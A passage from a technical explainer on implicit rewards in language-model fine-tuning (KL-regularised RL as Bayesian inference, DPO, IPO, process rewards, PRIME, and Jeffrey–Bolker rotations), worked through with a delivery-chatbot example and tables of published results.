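In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/τ) as the optimality likelihood and π* as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so fine-tuning conditions the model on the text being inoffensive. They set τ to 1 by treating r/τ as the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for any temperature τ.

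Suppose a customer asks a delivery company's chatbot where a parcel is, and the chatbot has four possible answers. The table gives the probability that a reviewer approves each answer.

| Answer | Before fine-tuning | Chance of approval | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the depot | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Only apologises | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Links to the tracking page | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
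| Asks for the order number | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Half of the original model's answers pass the review, and 40 per cent of those name the depot. The company could get the same distribution without training by generating answers until the reviewer approved one. Korbak and colleagues describe such filtering as another way of approximating the same posterior.

Exact conditioning and the variational version agree here because adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text. They can differ if the model searches the web or runs programs whose results it cannot predict.

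Without the KL penalty, the best policy would name the depot every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and say it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, since other methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution also work well. They concede that the Bayesian view does not yet explain some regularities of RLHF, such as why expected reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

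### From a model back to a reward

The same formula, solved for the reward, gives

r(x,y) = τ log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute for a language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a model without it. Their method, DPO, uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so τ log Z(x) cancels in the subtraction, and the probability becomes

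σ(τ log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − τ log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

DPO adjusts the language model directly to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under this formula, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for RLHF.

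The table shows the result of applying the inversion to the chatbot at τ = 0.1. The original reward is τ times the logarithm of the chance of approval.

| Answer | Original reward | Log-ratio of probabilities | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the depot | 0 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Only apologises | −0.139 | −0.693 | −0.069 |
| Links to the tracking page | −0.098 | −0.288 | −0.029 |
| Asks for the order number | −0.069 | 0 | 0 |

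Every implicit reward is 0.069 above the original reward, because Z(x) is 0.5 and −0.1 × log 0.5 = 0.069. The probability of the answer naming the depot rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and that of the apology fell from 0.1 to 0.05, so their rewards differ by 0.14. The implied probability that a person prefers the depot answer is σ(0.14), or 53 per cent.

Fine-tuning multiplied the odds between these two answers by four, yet the implied preference is close to even. At this temperature, an 80 per cent preference requires a reward gap of 1.39, so fine-tuning would have to multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

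The link to the tracking page is still the most probable answer, but its implicit reward is lower than the depot answer's. The link was even more probable before fine-tuning. *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets π_ref to 1 when the reference model is unavailable, so its score depends only on the fine-tuned model's probability and would rank the tracking link first despite this drop.

Recovering the original reward this way assumes that training reached the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. If training stops this way, the formula gives the reward for which the stopped model would be optimal, which may differ from the one the developers used.

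The model must also be flexible enough to express the reward function behind the human choices. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the inversion for a policy that can set the probability of each answer separately. A model with a limited number of parameters can express only some reward functions, which may not include that one.

### What the two models cannot reveal

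Adding 1 to the reward of every answer to the question about the parcel would not change the fine-tuned model, just as adding a constant does not change behaviour when every episode has the same length. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and optimal policy. Exactly one of these reward functions has the form τ log(π/π_ref), and the last column of the table shows it for the example.

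An implicit reward has a separate arbitrary constant for each prompt, whereas an ordinary utility function has only one. The implicit reward can therefore be used to rank answers to the same prompt, and even gambles between them, but not to compare the value of answers to different prompts.

Comparing implicit rewards across prompts can be misleading. Suppose a correct answer has the same original reward for two prompts. The reference policy always answers the first prompt correctly, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the implicit reward is zero. It answers the second correctly only 10 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning raises this to 90 per cent. At τ = 0.1, the correct answer's implicit reward is 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 0.22. The implicit rewards differ because the reference policy did worse on the second prompt, and the −τ log Z(x) term is larger when good answers are rare under that policy.

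The two models do not determine τ either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes τ as the coefficient that maps log-ratios to units of reward. If the chatbot's developers had used τ = 1, the order of the answers would be the same, but the same probabilities would imply a gap of 1.39 between the depot answer and the apology, and a preference of 80 per cent instead of 53.

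In one paper, Rafailov and colleagues used τ = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. Someone without the training records could estimate τ from how often people chose each answer, if the Bradley–Terry model describes those choices and the fine-tuned model fits them.

### Preferred answers can become less probable

DPO depends only on how the odds between two answers change, so both answers can lose probability while training appears to succeed. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the reference policy assigns a probability of 0.4 to answer A and 0.3 each to answers B and C, and the only comparison in the training data favours B over A.

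Suppose training lowers the probability of A to 0.004 and that of B to 0.03. The odds of B against A rise from 0.75 to 7.5, which fits the comparison better. But C now has a probability of 0.966, even though nobody has rated it. At τ = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.46 for A, −0.23 for B and 0.12 for C, so the unrated answer has the highest reward. The paper argues that cancelling Z(x) leaves the model without enough information to learn well-calibrated probabilities.

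Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a different explanation for why chosen answers often lose probability. Averaged over the reference policy's own answers, the implicit reward is −τ KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. Developers often create the reference policy by training a model on the chosen answers. If the reference policy reproduces the distribution of chosen answers exactly, the average implicit reward of those answers becomes negative once fine-tuning changes the policy's distribution.

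Their experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model fits this account. After initial training of this kind, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell during DPO, although the gap between them widened. Without that training, the implicit rewards of chosen answers stayed above zero. A negative implicit reward therefore does not mean that people disliked an answer.

### Rewards for single tokens

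A language model writes one token at a time, so we can also treat the text so far as the state s and the next token as the action a. Rafailov and colleagues show in the same 2024 paper that, at the optimum,

τ log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the text with the new token added and V is the soft value, which is zero once the answer is complete. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, meaning how much better the outlook is with this token than it was before the model chose it.

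For example, suppose the chatbot first names one of two depots and then adds a closing word. The reference policy chooses either depot with probability 0.5, and τ = 1. The reward arrives only after the closing word, and is 0 if the depot is right and −2 if it is wrong. Before the first word, the soft value is log(0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−2)) = −0.57. The fine-tuned model names the right depot 88 per cent of the time, so the log-ratio is 0.57 for the right name and −1.43 for the wrong one. The log-ratio for the closing word is zero in both cases. The penalty therefore shows up in the log-ratio for the wrong name, even though it arrives after the closing word.

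Summing the log-ratios over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus τ log Z(x), which is the value V at the prompt. The sum is therefore the implicit reward of the whole answer.

The split between tokens is weaker evidence about the original reward. A penalty of −2 would produce the same fine-tuned model whether it fell on the wrong name or at the end of the answer. More generally, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward, for any function Φ that is zero at the end of an answer, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that these additions cancel over a whole response, except for a term that depends only on the prompt.

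Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in a model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had mentioned a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 in an interview and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the offer in the summary to 250,000 for a management position. The log-ratios picked out both errors and changed little for the other tokens. They present this as a qualitative example and call for larger studies, since one example cannot show how often the log-ratios identify the right tokens.

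Under the token-level formula, a program that searches for the most probable answer is maximising r + τ log π_ref, not r alone, which is why the chatbot's most probable answer is still the tracking link. In tests of such a search on 256 posts, keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the long summaries as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

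### When every comparison goes the same way

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability p implies a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 1.39 for an 80 per cent preference and 4.60 for 99 per cent, but it is infinite if everyone prefers the same answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is.

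*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a finite optimal reward exists if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Human preferences may usually meet this condition, but the frequencies observed in small samples often do not. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer, three independent comparisons will all favour it 51 per cent of the time. With only one comparison for a pair of answers, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1.

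Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less prone to this problem because its reward model fits the data imperfectly and so avoids infinite rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, but developers can still stop training early.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses this problem by defining an answer's reward as the probability that a person prefers it to another answer drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always matters. In training, IPO moves the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers towards 1/(2τ), whereas DPO can keep widening it.

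The table shows the optimal probability of the winning answer when there are two answers, everyone prefers the same one, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5.

| τ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 51.2% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also ran a simulation with three possible answers, in which each pair was compared once and the results gave a consistent ranking. DPO converged on the top answer at every temperature they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. All their experiments used only three or four possible answers, so the results support the mathematical argument but do not show how much the problem affects language models.

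The meaning of an implicit reward depends on the training method. Under DPO, the gap of 0.14 between the depot answer and the apology implies a preference probability of 53 per cent. Under IPO, if those were the only two answers and they appeared equally often in the comparisons, the gap would equal the preference probability minus one half, so the same gap would imply 64 per cent.

An implicit reward can also hide preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices best with equal rewards, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged and the implied preference is 50 per cent for every pair. RLHF with the best-fitting reward would also leave the policy unchanged.

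### Any pair of models implies a reward

The inversion works even if nobody trained the model on a reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states that any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, given the KL penalty. The only requirement is that the policy and the reference model give nonzero probability to the same answers. Substituting τ log(π/π_ref) for r in the formula for the optimal policy gives π_ref × π/π_ref, which equals π.

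Suppose the delivery company rounds its chatbot's parameters to save memory, and this happens to raise the probability of one answer from 0.20 to 0.21. At τ = 0.1, the rounded model implies a reward of 0.005 for that answer. It also implies a reward for every other answer and is exactly optimal for the resulting reward function, although the rounding did not reflect anyone's preferences. Exchanging the two models reverses the sign of every reward. Comparing the original chatbot with itself gives a reward of zero everywhere, however helpful or harmful its answers are.

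The existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that the model represents that reward internally or uses it to choose its words, because the reward is calculated only from the probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models. Two models fine-tuned from the same original would have the same implicit reward if they assigned the same probabilities, even if their internal workings were entirely different. The claim that an implicit reward captures what people want is stronger, because people's judgments of answers outside the training data could prove it wrong.

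## Do implicit rewards work outside the training data?

Implicit rewards usually rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than explicit reward models, although they do about as well in some tests and better in a few. The difference is greatest when the wording changes, because implicit rewards depend heavily on the exact tokens of an answer. Researchers have used them successfully to choose between solutions to mathematics problems and as a training signal, but in those cases the test problems resembled the training problems, or the researchers kept retraining the reward on new answers.

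Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 but did not settle how well it generalises compared with an explicit reward function. Their initial results suggested that models trained with DPO and with PPO perform about equally well on new kinds of data.

### Accuracy on new datasets

An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that converts the model's internal representation of a finished answer into a single number. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit rewards on the same comparisons and measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the unknown constant for each prompt does not affect the test.

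The experiments used three language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and three training datasets. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF contain human judgments of chatbot answers, while UltraFeedback contains judgments by GPT-4. The experiments tested each reward on new pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the three models.

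| Training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

On familiar data, neither explicit nor implicit rewards are better overall. On other datasets, explicit rewards are ahead by 2.8 percentage points on average and win over 90 per cent of the individual comparisons. This gap is much smaller than the drop both kinds show when moved from their own dataset to another, which is about 10 points for explicit rewards and 13 for implicit ones.

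One exception was Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena data. Its implicit reward scored 60.1 per cent on RewardBench, a collection of chat, safety and reasoning tests, while its explicit reward scored 56.3 per cent. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the explicit reward scored higher, at 69.4 per cent against 63.8 per cent.

The datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. In one test, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had other models write the answers. In another, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit reward did better in both.

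They then used each reward to choose training examples for two more rounds of DPO. The starting model's answers beat GPT-4's 10.1 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. This rose to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward and 11.1 per cent with the less accurate implicit reward.

### Why the exact words matter

One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can recognise good answers without being able to write them. For example, if fine-tuning raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, its log-ratio is 2.3, but the model will still almost never write it.

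They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They trained both kinds of reward to tell correct routes from incorrect ones, using the small language model Pythia-1B. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0 per cent, but the model behind the implicit reward could not produce any correct routes.

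Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to how training changes the probabilities of tokens. Suppose a customer asks the delivery company's chatbot whether a parcel has left the depot, and reviewers prefer "Yes" to "No". The chatbot can also answer "Yeah" or "Nope", but the training data never include these words. Training raises the model's raw score (logit) for "Yes" by 1 and lowers the one for "No" by 1. At τ = 1, the results are:

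| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.08 | −1.28 |
| Yeah | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| Nope | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.28 |

"Yeah" means the same as "Yes", but its reward has fallen and now equals that of "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens with one-token answers if training leaves the model's internal representations fixed. The implicit reward then does no better than guessing on words absent from training. An explicit reward can rank them correctly if the model represents "Yeah" and "Yes" similarly.

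With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including paraphrases of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, trained four small language models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases of the answers. The explicit rewards ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked about 2 per cent correctly.

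This test used very few distinct answers, which makes it easy to learn the wording instead of the meaning. Razin and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback (chat) and RewardMATH (mathematics solutions). The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. For rewards trained on UltraFeedback, new wording includes paraphrases and translations, and a new subject means mathematics or code. For those trained on RewardMATH, new wording includes mathematics problems from another test set, and a new subject means chat or code.

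| Training data and test | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, same dataset | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback, new wording | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback, new subject | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| RewardMATH, same dataset | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardMATH, new wording | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardMATH, new subject | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The gap remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and when they trained the explicit reward on the representation of every token in an answer instead of only that of the finished answer. These controls make it less likely that either difference causes the gap.

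The results for new subjects conflict with those of Lin and colleagues. After training on UltraFeedback, their explicit reward for Gemma-2B scored 83.0 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning tests, while the implicit one scored 71.7 per cent. The two papers' results also differ on familiar UltraFeedback data, where Lin and colleagues found a much smaller gap. The papers used different language models and training settings, so neither result shows which kind of reward is better for new subjects in general.

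Other comparisons mostly favour explicit rewards. *AgentRM* (2025) found that explicit rewards worked better than implicit rewards or a language model acting as judge on tasks for language-model agents. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored 55.4 on average. An explicit reward model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 64.7, and a newer Skywork model based on Qwen3 scored 70.0. These models had different training data, so the kind of reward may account for only part of the difference.

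### Scoring steps without labelling them

An implicit reward can score part of an answer as well as the whole. This is useful in mathematics, where a solution can go wrong halfway through. Process reward models score each step, but training them normally requires a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained only on whether each final answer was correct, and scored each step by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens.

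The log-ratios up to step t add up to

q_t = τ log E[exp(r/τ)]

where r is the implicit reward of the finished answer and the average is over the ways the reference policy might continue. Yuan and colleagues call this an exact expectation of the reward, but it is the same optimistic average as in exact conditioning, so it lies between the ordinary average and the reward of the best continuation.

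This formula, like the implicit reward itself, holds for any such pair of models, so a high score does not guarantee that a step is likely to lead to a correct answer. For that guarantee, the implicit rewards of finished answers must also match the answers' correctness.

Yuan and colleagues trained their reward models, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. For the test, three other models or copies of the same one wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The reward model then selected the solution whose worst step had the highest score. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

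| Method of selection | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 39.1 |
| AutoPSV | 45.7 |
| Llama's own log-probabilities, before reward training | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.8 |
| Implicit reward, trained on separate right/wrong labels | 48.4 |
| Implicit reward, trained with DPO | 50.4 |

Yuan and colleagues retrained two earlier methods that create step labels automatically, AutoPSV and Math-Shepherd, on the same data. Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling many continuations from it, so developing it took 38.8 times as much compute as the implicit reward with right/wrong labels. The implicit reward's savings in compute are much larger than its gain in accuracy. Llama's log-probabilities alone provided more than half of the improvement over a single solution.

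The test problems were also similar to the training problems. Adding general chat or programming data to the training set did not help. A practical problem with the method is that inserting extra tokens changes the probabilities and therefore the implicit rewards. For this reason, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does not use blank lines to mark the steps for its implicit reward model, as it does for most of the reward models it trains.

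After DPO training, the model's own accuracy at solving problems fell from 45.2 to 25.8 per cent, even though its log-ratios were the best at selecting other models' solutions. If it had reached the optimum for a reward that favours correct answers, it would have solved at least as many problems as the reference policy. Its scores must therefore be useful for some other reason than being at that optimum.

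### Retraining the reward as the model learns

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these scores in a reinforcement learning method called PRIME. The language model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code. PRIME uses the results to update a separate implicit reward model, whose log-ratios provide a reward for every token without anyone labelling the tokens. It then trains the language model on a combination of these token rewards and the reward for the final result.

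Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 28.8 per cent across seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after initial fine-tuning. After 240 steps of reinforcement learning, PRIME reached 41.0 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent for the same training with only the final reward. PRIME had already reached 36.8 per cent after 80 steps. It did better on six benchmarks and tied on the seventh.

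Updating the reward model was important. A reward model that Cui and colleagues had trained beforehand on additional solutions worked less well, especially when they kept it fixed. As the language model learns, its solutions become less like the data that a fixed reward model was trained on. PRIME avoids much of this problem by labelling new solutions throughout training, which is possible only when a program can check the results.

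The results may also depend on the language model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. Some of PRIME's rise from 28.8 per cent may therefore have little to do with the quality of its rewards. The comparison between PRIME and training on final rewards alone is stronger evidence because both methods started from the same model, but it does not show that other models would benefit equally.

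Researchers have since adapted the idea to other tasks. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies it to machine translation. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME needs yes/no results. Its own method instead learns from comparisons between an agent's attempts at the same task. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) works with whole turns of a conversation, and warns that rewards for single tokens often fit the training data but generalise poorly.

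### Rewards from a model's own logits

Next-token training gives a model a logit for every possible next token, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, interpret the logits as soft Q-values and work backwards to a reward. For a text s and next token a, it is

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text with the token added and V is the soft value calculated from the logits. This needs no comparisons, reward training or reference policy. Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving τ times the answer's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt.

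As with log-ratios, the split of the reward between tokens is ambiguous. Adding 1 to every logit after the text s′ leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves 1 unit of reward from the token that led to s′ to the next token. The ranking of complete answers to the same prompt does not change.

That ranking favours probable answers. Li and colleagues observe that an answer common in the training data will have a high reward. Rewarding common answers is reasonable if the people who wrote the data usually gave good ones, but a widespread mistake would also score well. Long answers tend to score badly because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of −1.1 and a 50-token answer has −5.3.

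Asking the model a further question can avoid this penalty. Li and colleagues show that their formula covers an existing method, which asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their version uses the logarithm of that probability, which ranks the answers the same way. Each score is then based on one token, however long the answer is.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that the people who wrote the training data acted as optimal agents with an entropy bonus. If the model's log-probabilities differ from theirs by at most ε for every token, the error in a predicted preference probability is at most τHε/2, where H is the answer's length in tokens. For a 100-token answer with τ = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

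Li and colleagues report that their reward outperformed language models acting as judges and could surpass explicitly trained reward models. Yuan and colleagues found more limited support. Llama's log-probabilities helped select mathematics solutions, but training on right/wrong labels or comparisons improved the selection.

### Before training reaches the optimum

Until training reaches the optimum, an answer's implicit reward also reflects how far training has progressed for that answer. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for answer A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. At τ = 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of A against C by about 22,000 (e¹⁰) and the odds of B against C by about 20 (e³).

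If A appears rarely in the training data, training might stop when A's odds have risen by a factor of 7.4 and B's by a factor of 12.2. The implicit rewards relative to C are then 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B, so B ranks above A. We can't detect this error from the two models' probabilities, because the partly trained model is still optimal for its own implicit reward.

Another difficulty with training on separate right/wrong labels is that it treats σ(r) as the probability that an answer is correct, even though r can be too small to express a high probability. If the reference policy is right 80 per cent of the time, fine-tuning can raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most 1.25, because that total cannot exceed one. If all correct answers share the same reward, that reward is at most 0.011 at τ = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, and σ(0.011) is only 50.3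 per cent.

The model can still fit the labels of a few training examples by greatly raising the probabilities of their answers. To predict a 90 per cent chance that an answer is correct, it must multiply that answer's probability by about 10¹⁹. This is possible for long answers with tiny initial probabilities, but not for all correct answers together. The model can still rank correct answers above wrong ones, because it can lower the probabilities of wrong answers as far as necessary.

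Changing τ after training multiplies every implicit reward by the same number, so it cannot make a ranking more accurate. It does matter when a method adds the implicit reward to another reward, as PRIME does. Changing τ before training can produce a different model. Lin and colleagues tried several settings for Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, and the best accuracy on familiar data was 80.5 per cent at τ = 0.03 and 80.4 per cent at τ = 0.1. This suggests that the exact value matters little for familiar data, but does not show how it affects accuracy on unfamiliar data.

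Changing the reference policy can reverse a ranking. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the chatbot's depot answer from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowered that of the tracking link from 0.60 to 0.45. Suppose a version saved partway through training had given them probabilities of 0.38 and 0.40. With that version as the reference, the log-ratios are 0.05 for the depot answer and 0.12 for the tracking link, so the link now ranks first. The log-ratio measures only the change since the reference, and most of the rise in the depot answer's probability came before that version was saved.

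In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the reference policy made little difference. Dropping it adds τ log π_ref to the implicit reward, and Llama's log-probabilities were already a useful score for mathematics. There is less reason to expect log-probabilities to be useful in tasks where common answers are often bad.

*Reward Bias Substitution* treats an implicit reward as a substitute for an explicit one only if the implicit reward is bounded. It notes that this condition holds if the policy optimises a bounded reward, but can fail if the policy collapses or drifts outside its training data. For example, if training lowers an unfamiliar answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the answer's implicit reward is −6.9τ. This apparently strong judgment against the answer may be a side effect of training on other answers.

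## Can behaviour tell an agent's utilities from its beliefs?

An observer cannot fully separate an agent's utilities from its beliefs using choices alone, because different combinations of the two can produce the same choices. Some combinations involve strange beliefs, such as that betting on a coin changes how it lands, and the observer can rule these out by assuming that the agent does not hold such beliefs. Others involve only ordinary beliefs, and to choose between those the observer needs other evidence, such as how the agent learns, what it reports or how it works internally.

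Economists call this an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes it as the defining challenge for econometricians, who mostly work with data they did not generate.

### Trading probability for utility

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a decision theory that assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I take the van". The mathematician Ethan Bolker published axioms for it in 1966. A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true.

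This theory allows an observer to change an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing any preference. For a number β (here a free parameter, not an inverse temperature), the change is

p′ ∝ p × (1 + βu)

u′ = u/(1 + βu)

In the new average, the factor 1 + βu cancels from each outcome's contribution and remains only in the normalising sum, so the new expected utility of an option with expected utility U is U/(1 + βU). This increases with U, so the options keep their order. Demski (2018), in *Probability is real and value is complex*, calls the change a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

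Suppose the courier can take a sure utility of 0.4 or bet on a fair coin, with a utility of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The bet is better because its expected utility is 0.5. With β = 1, the probability of heads becomes 2/3 and the utility of winning becomes 0.5, so the bet's expected utility becomes 0.33. The sure option's utility becomes 0.4/1.4 = 0.29, so the bet still ranks first.

The original courier has accurate beliefs and is neutral about risk. The new one is too optimistic about winning, but it is also risk-averse because u/(1 + u) flattens as u rises. These two differences cancel. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that optimism and caution can offset each other in this way.

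If the courier bets on tails instead, the same calculation gives tails a probability of 2/3. In this description, the courier has the odd belief that the coin tends to land on whichever side the courier has backed.

Demski gives a similar example with two paths and two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table shows the effect of β = −0.5 if the traveller initially considers both paths equally likely.

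| World and path | Utility | Probability | New utility | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Left World, right path | −1 | 0.25 | −0.67 | 0.375 |
| Right World, left path | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.3125 |
| Right World, right path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.1875 |

The left path is better in both descriptions, at 0.25 against −0.25 before the change and 0.29 against −0.22 after it. But the choice of path was originally independent of the world, and now going left lowers the probability of Left World from 50 to 29 per cent.

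One commenter asked how such a correlation could arise, and another noted that an agent who considers the world independent of the path could not have these beliefs. Demski accepts that the result is counterintuitive. He says Savage's axioms make the rotation impossible, but in his opinion they are "cheating to rule it out".

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains why Jeffrey's theory determines an agent's probabilities and utilities less tightly than Savage's. Savage's theory requires preferences between gambles that attach any outcome to any event, including gambles that could not exist, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory uses only propositions with the probabilities the agent already gives them, so it has less data about the agent's preferences.

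### What the rotation leaves fixed

In Jeffrey's theory, choices can still reveal whether an agent considers two equally good propositions equally probable. Suppose a missing parcel is at the north depot, at the south depot or lost, and the courier would be equally happy to find it at either depot. If the courier is also indifferent between learning "north depot or lost" and "south depot or lost", the courier must consider the two depots equally probable. Broome describes this test when he explains one of Bolker's axioms. The rotation cannot change the test's result, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally good propositions by the same factor.

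The factor 1 + βu must also be positive for every possible outcome. With β = 1, a utility of −2 gives a factor of −1 and therefore a negative probability. The formula for the new utility gives −2/−1 = 2, which would rank this outcome above one with a utility of 0. If utilities range from −10 to 0, as in the mountain example, β can be any number below 0.1. If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only β = 0 works, and the agent's choices then determine its probabilities exactly.

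Broome notes that it is hard to say what distinguishes preferences of this last kind. Lacking a best or worst prospect is not enough, because preferences that a bounded utility function represents can lack them too. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, which Broome calls "intuitively opaque".

A utility function with a limit on only one side can become bounded. For example, if an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, n, no optimality likelihood can express it. With β = 1, the utility becomes n/(n + 1), which stays below 1 and can serve directly as a probability of success. The agent would still give up one paperclip for a one-in-a-million chance of two million, but now because its own probability of winning has become 2/3. The gamble's expected utility is therefore 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the single paperclip.

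A bounded utility function therefore makes an agent turn down long shots only if the agent's probabilities stay the same.

### Preference as a second probability distribution

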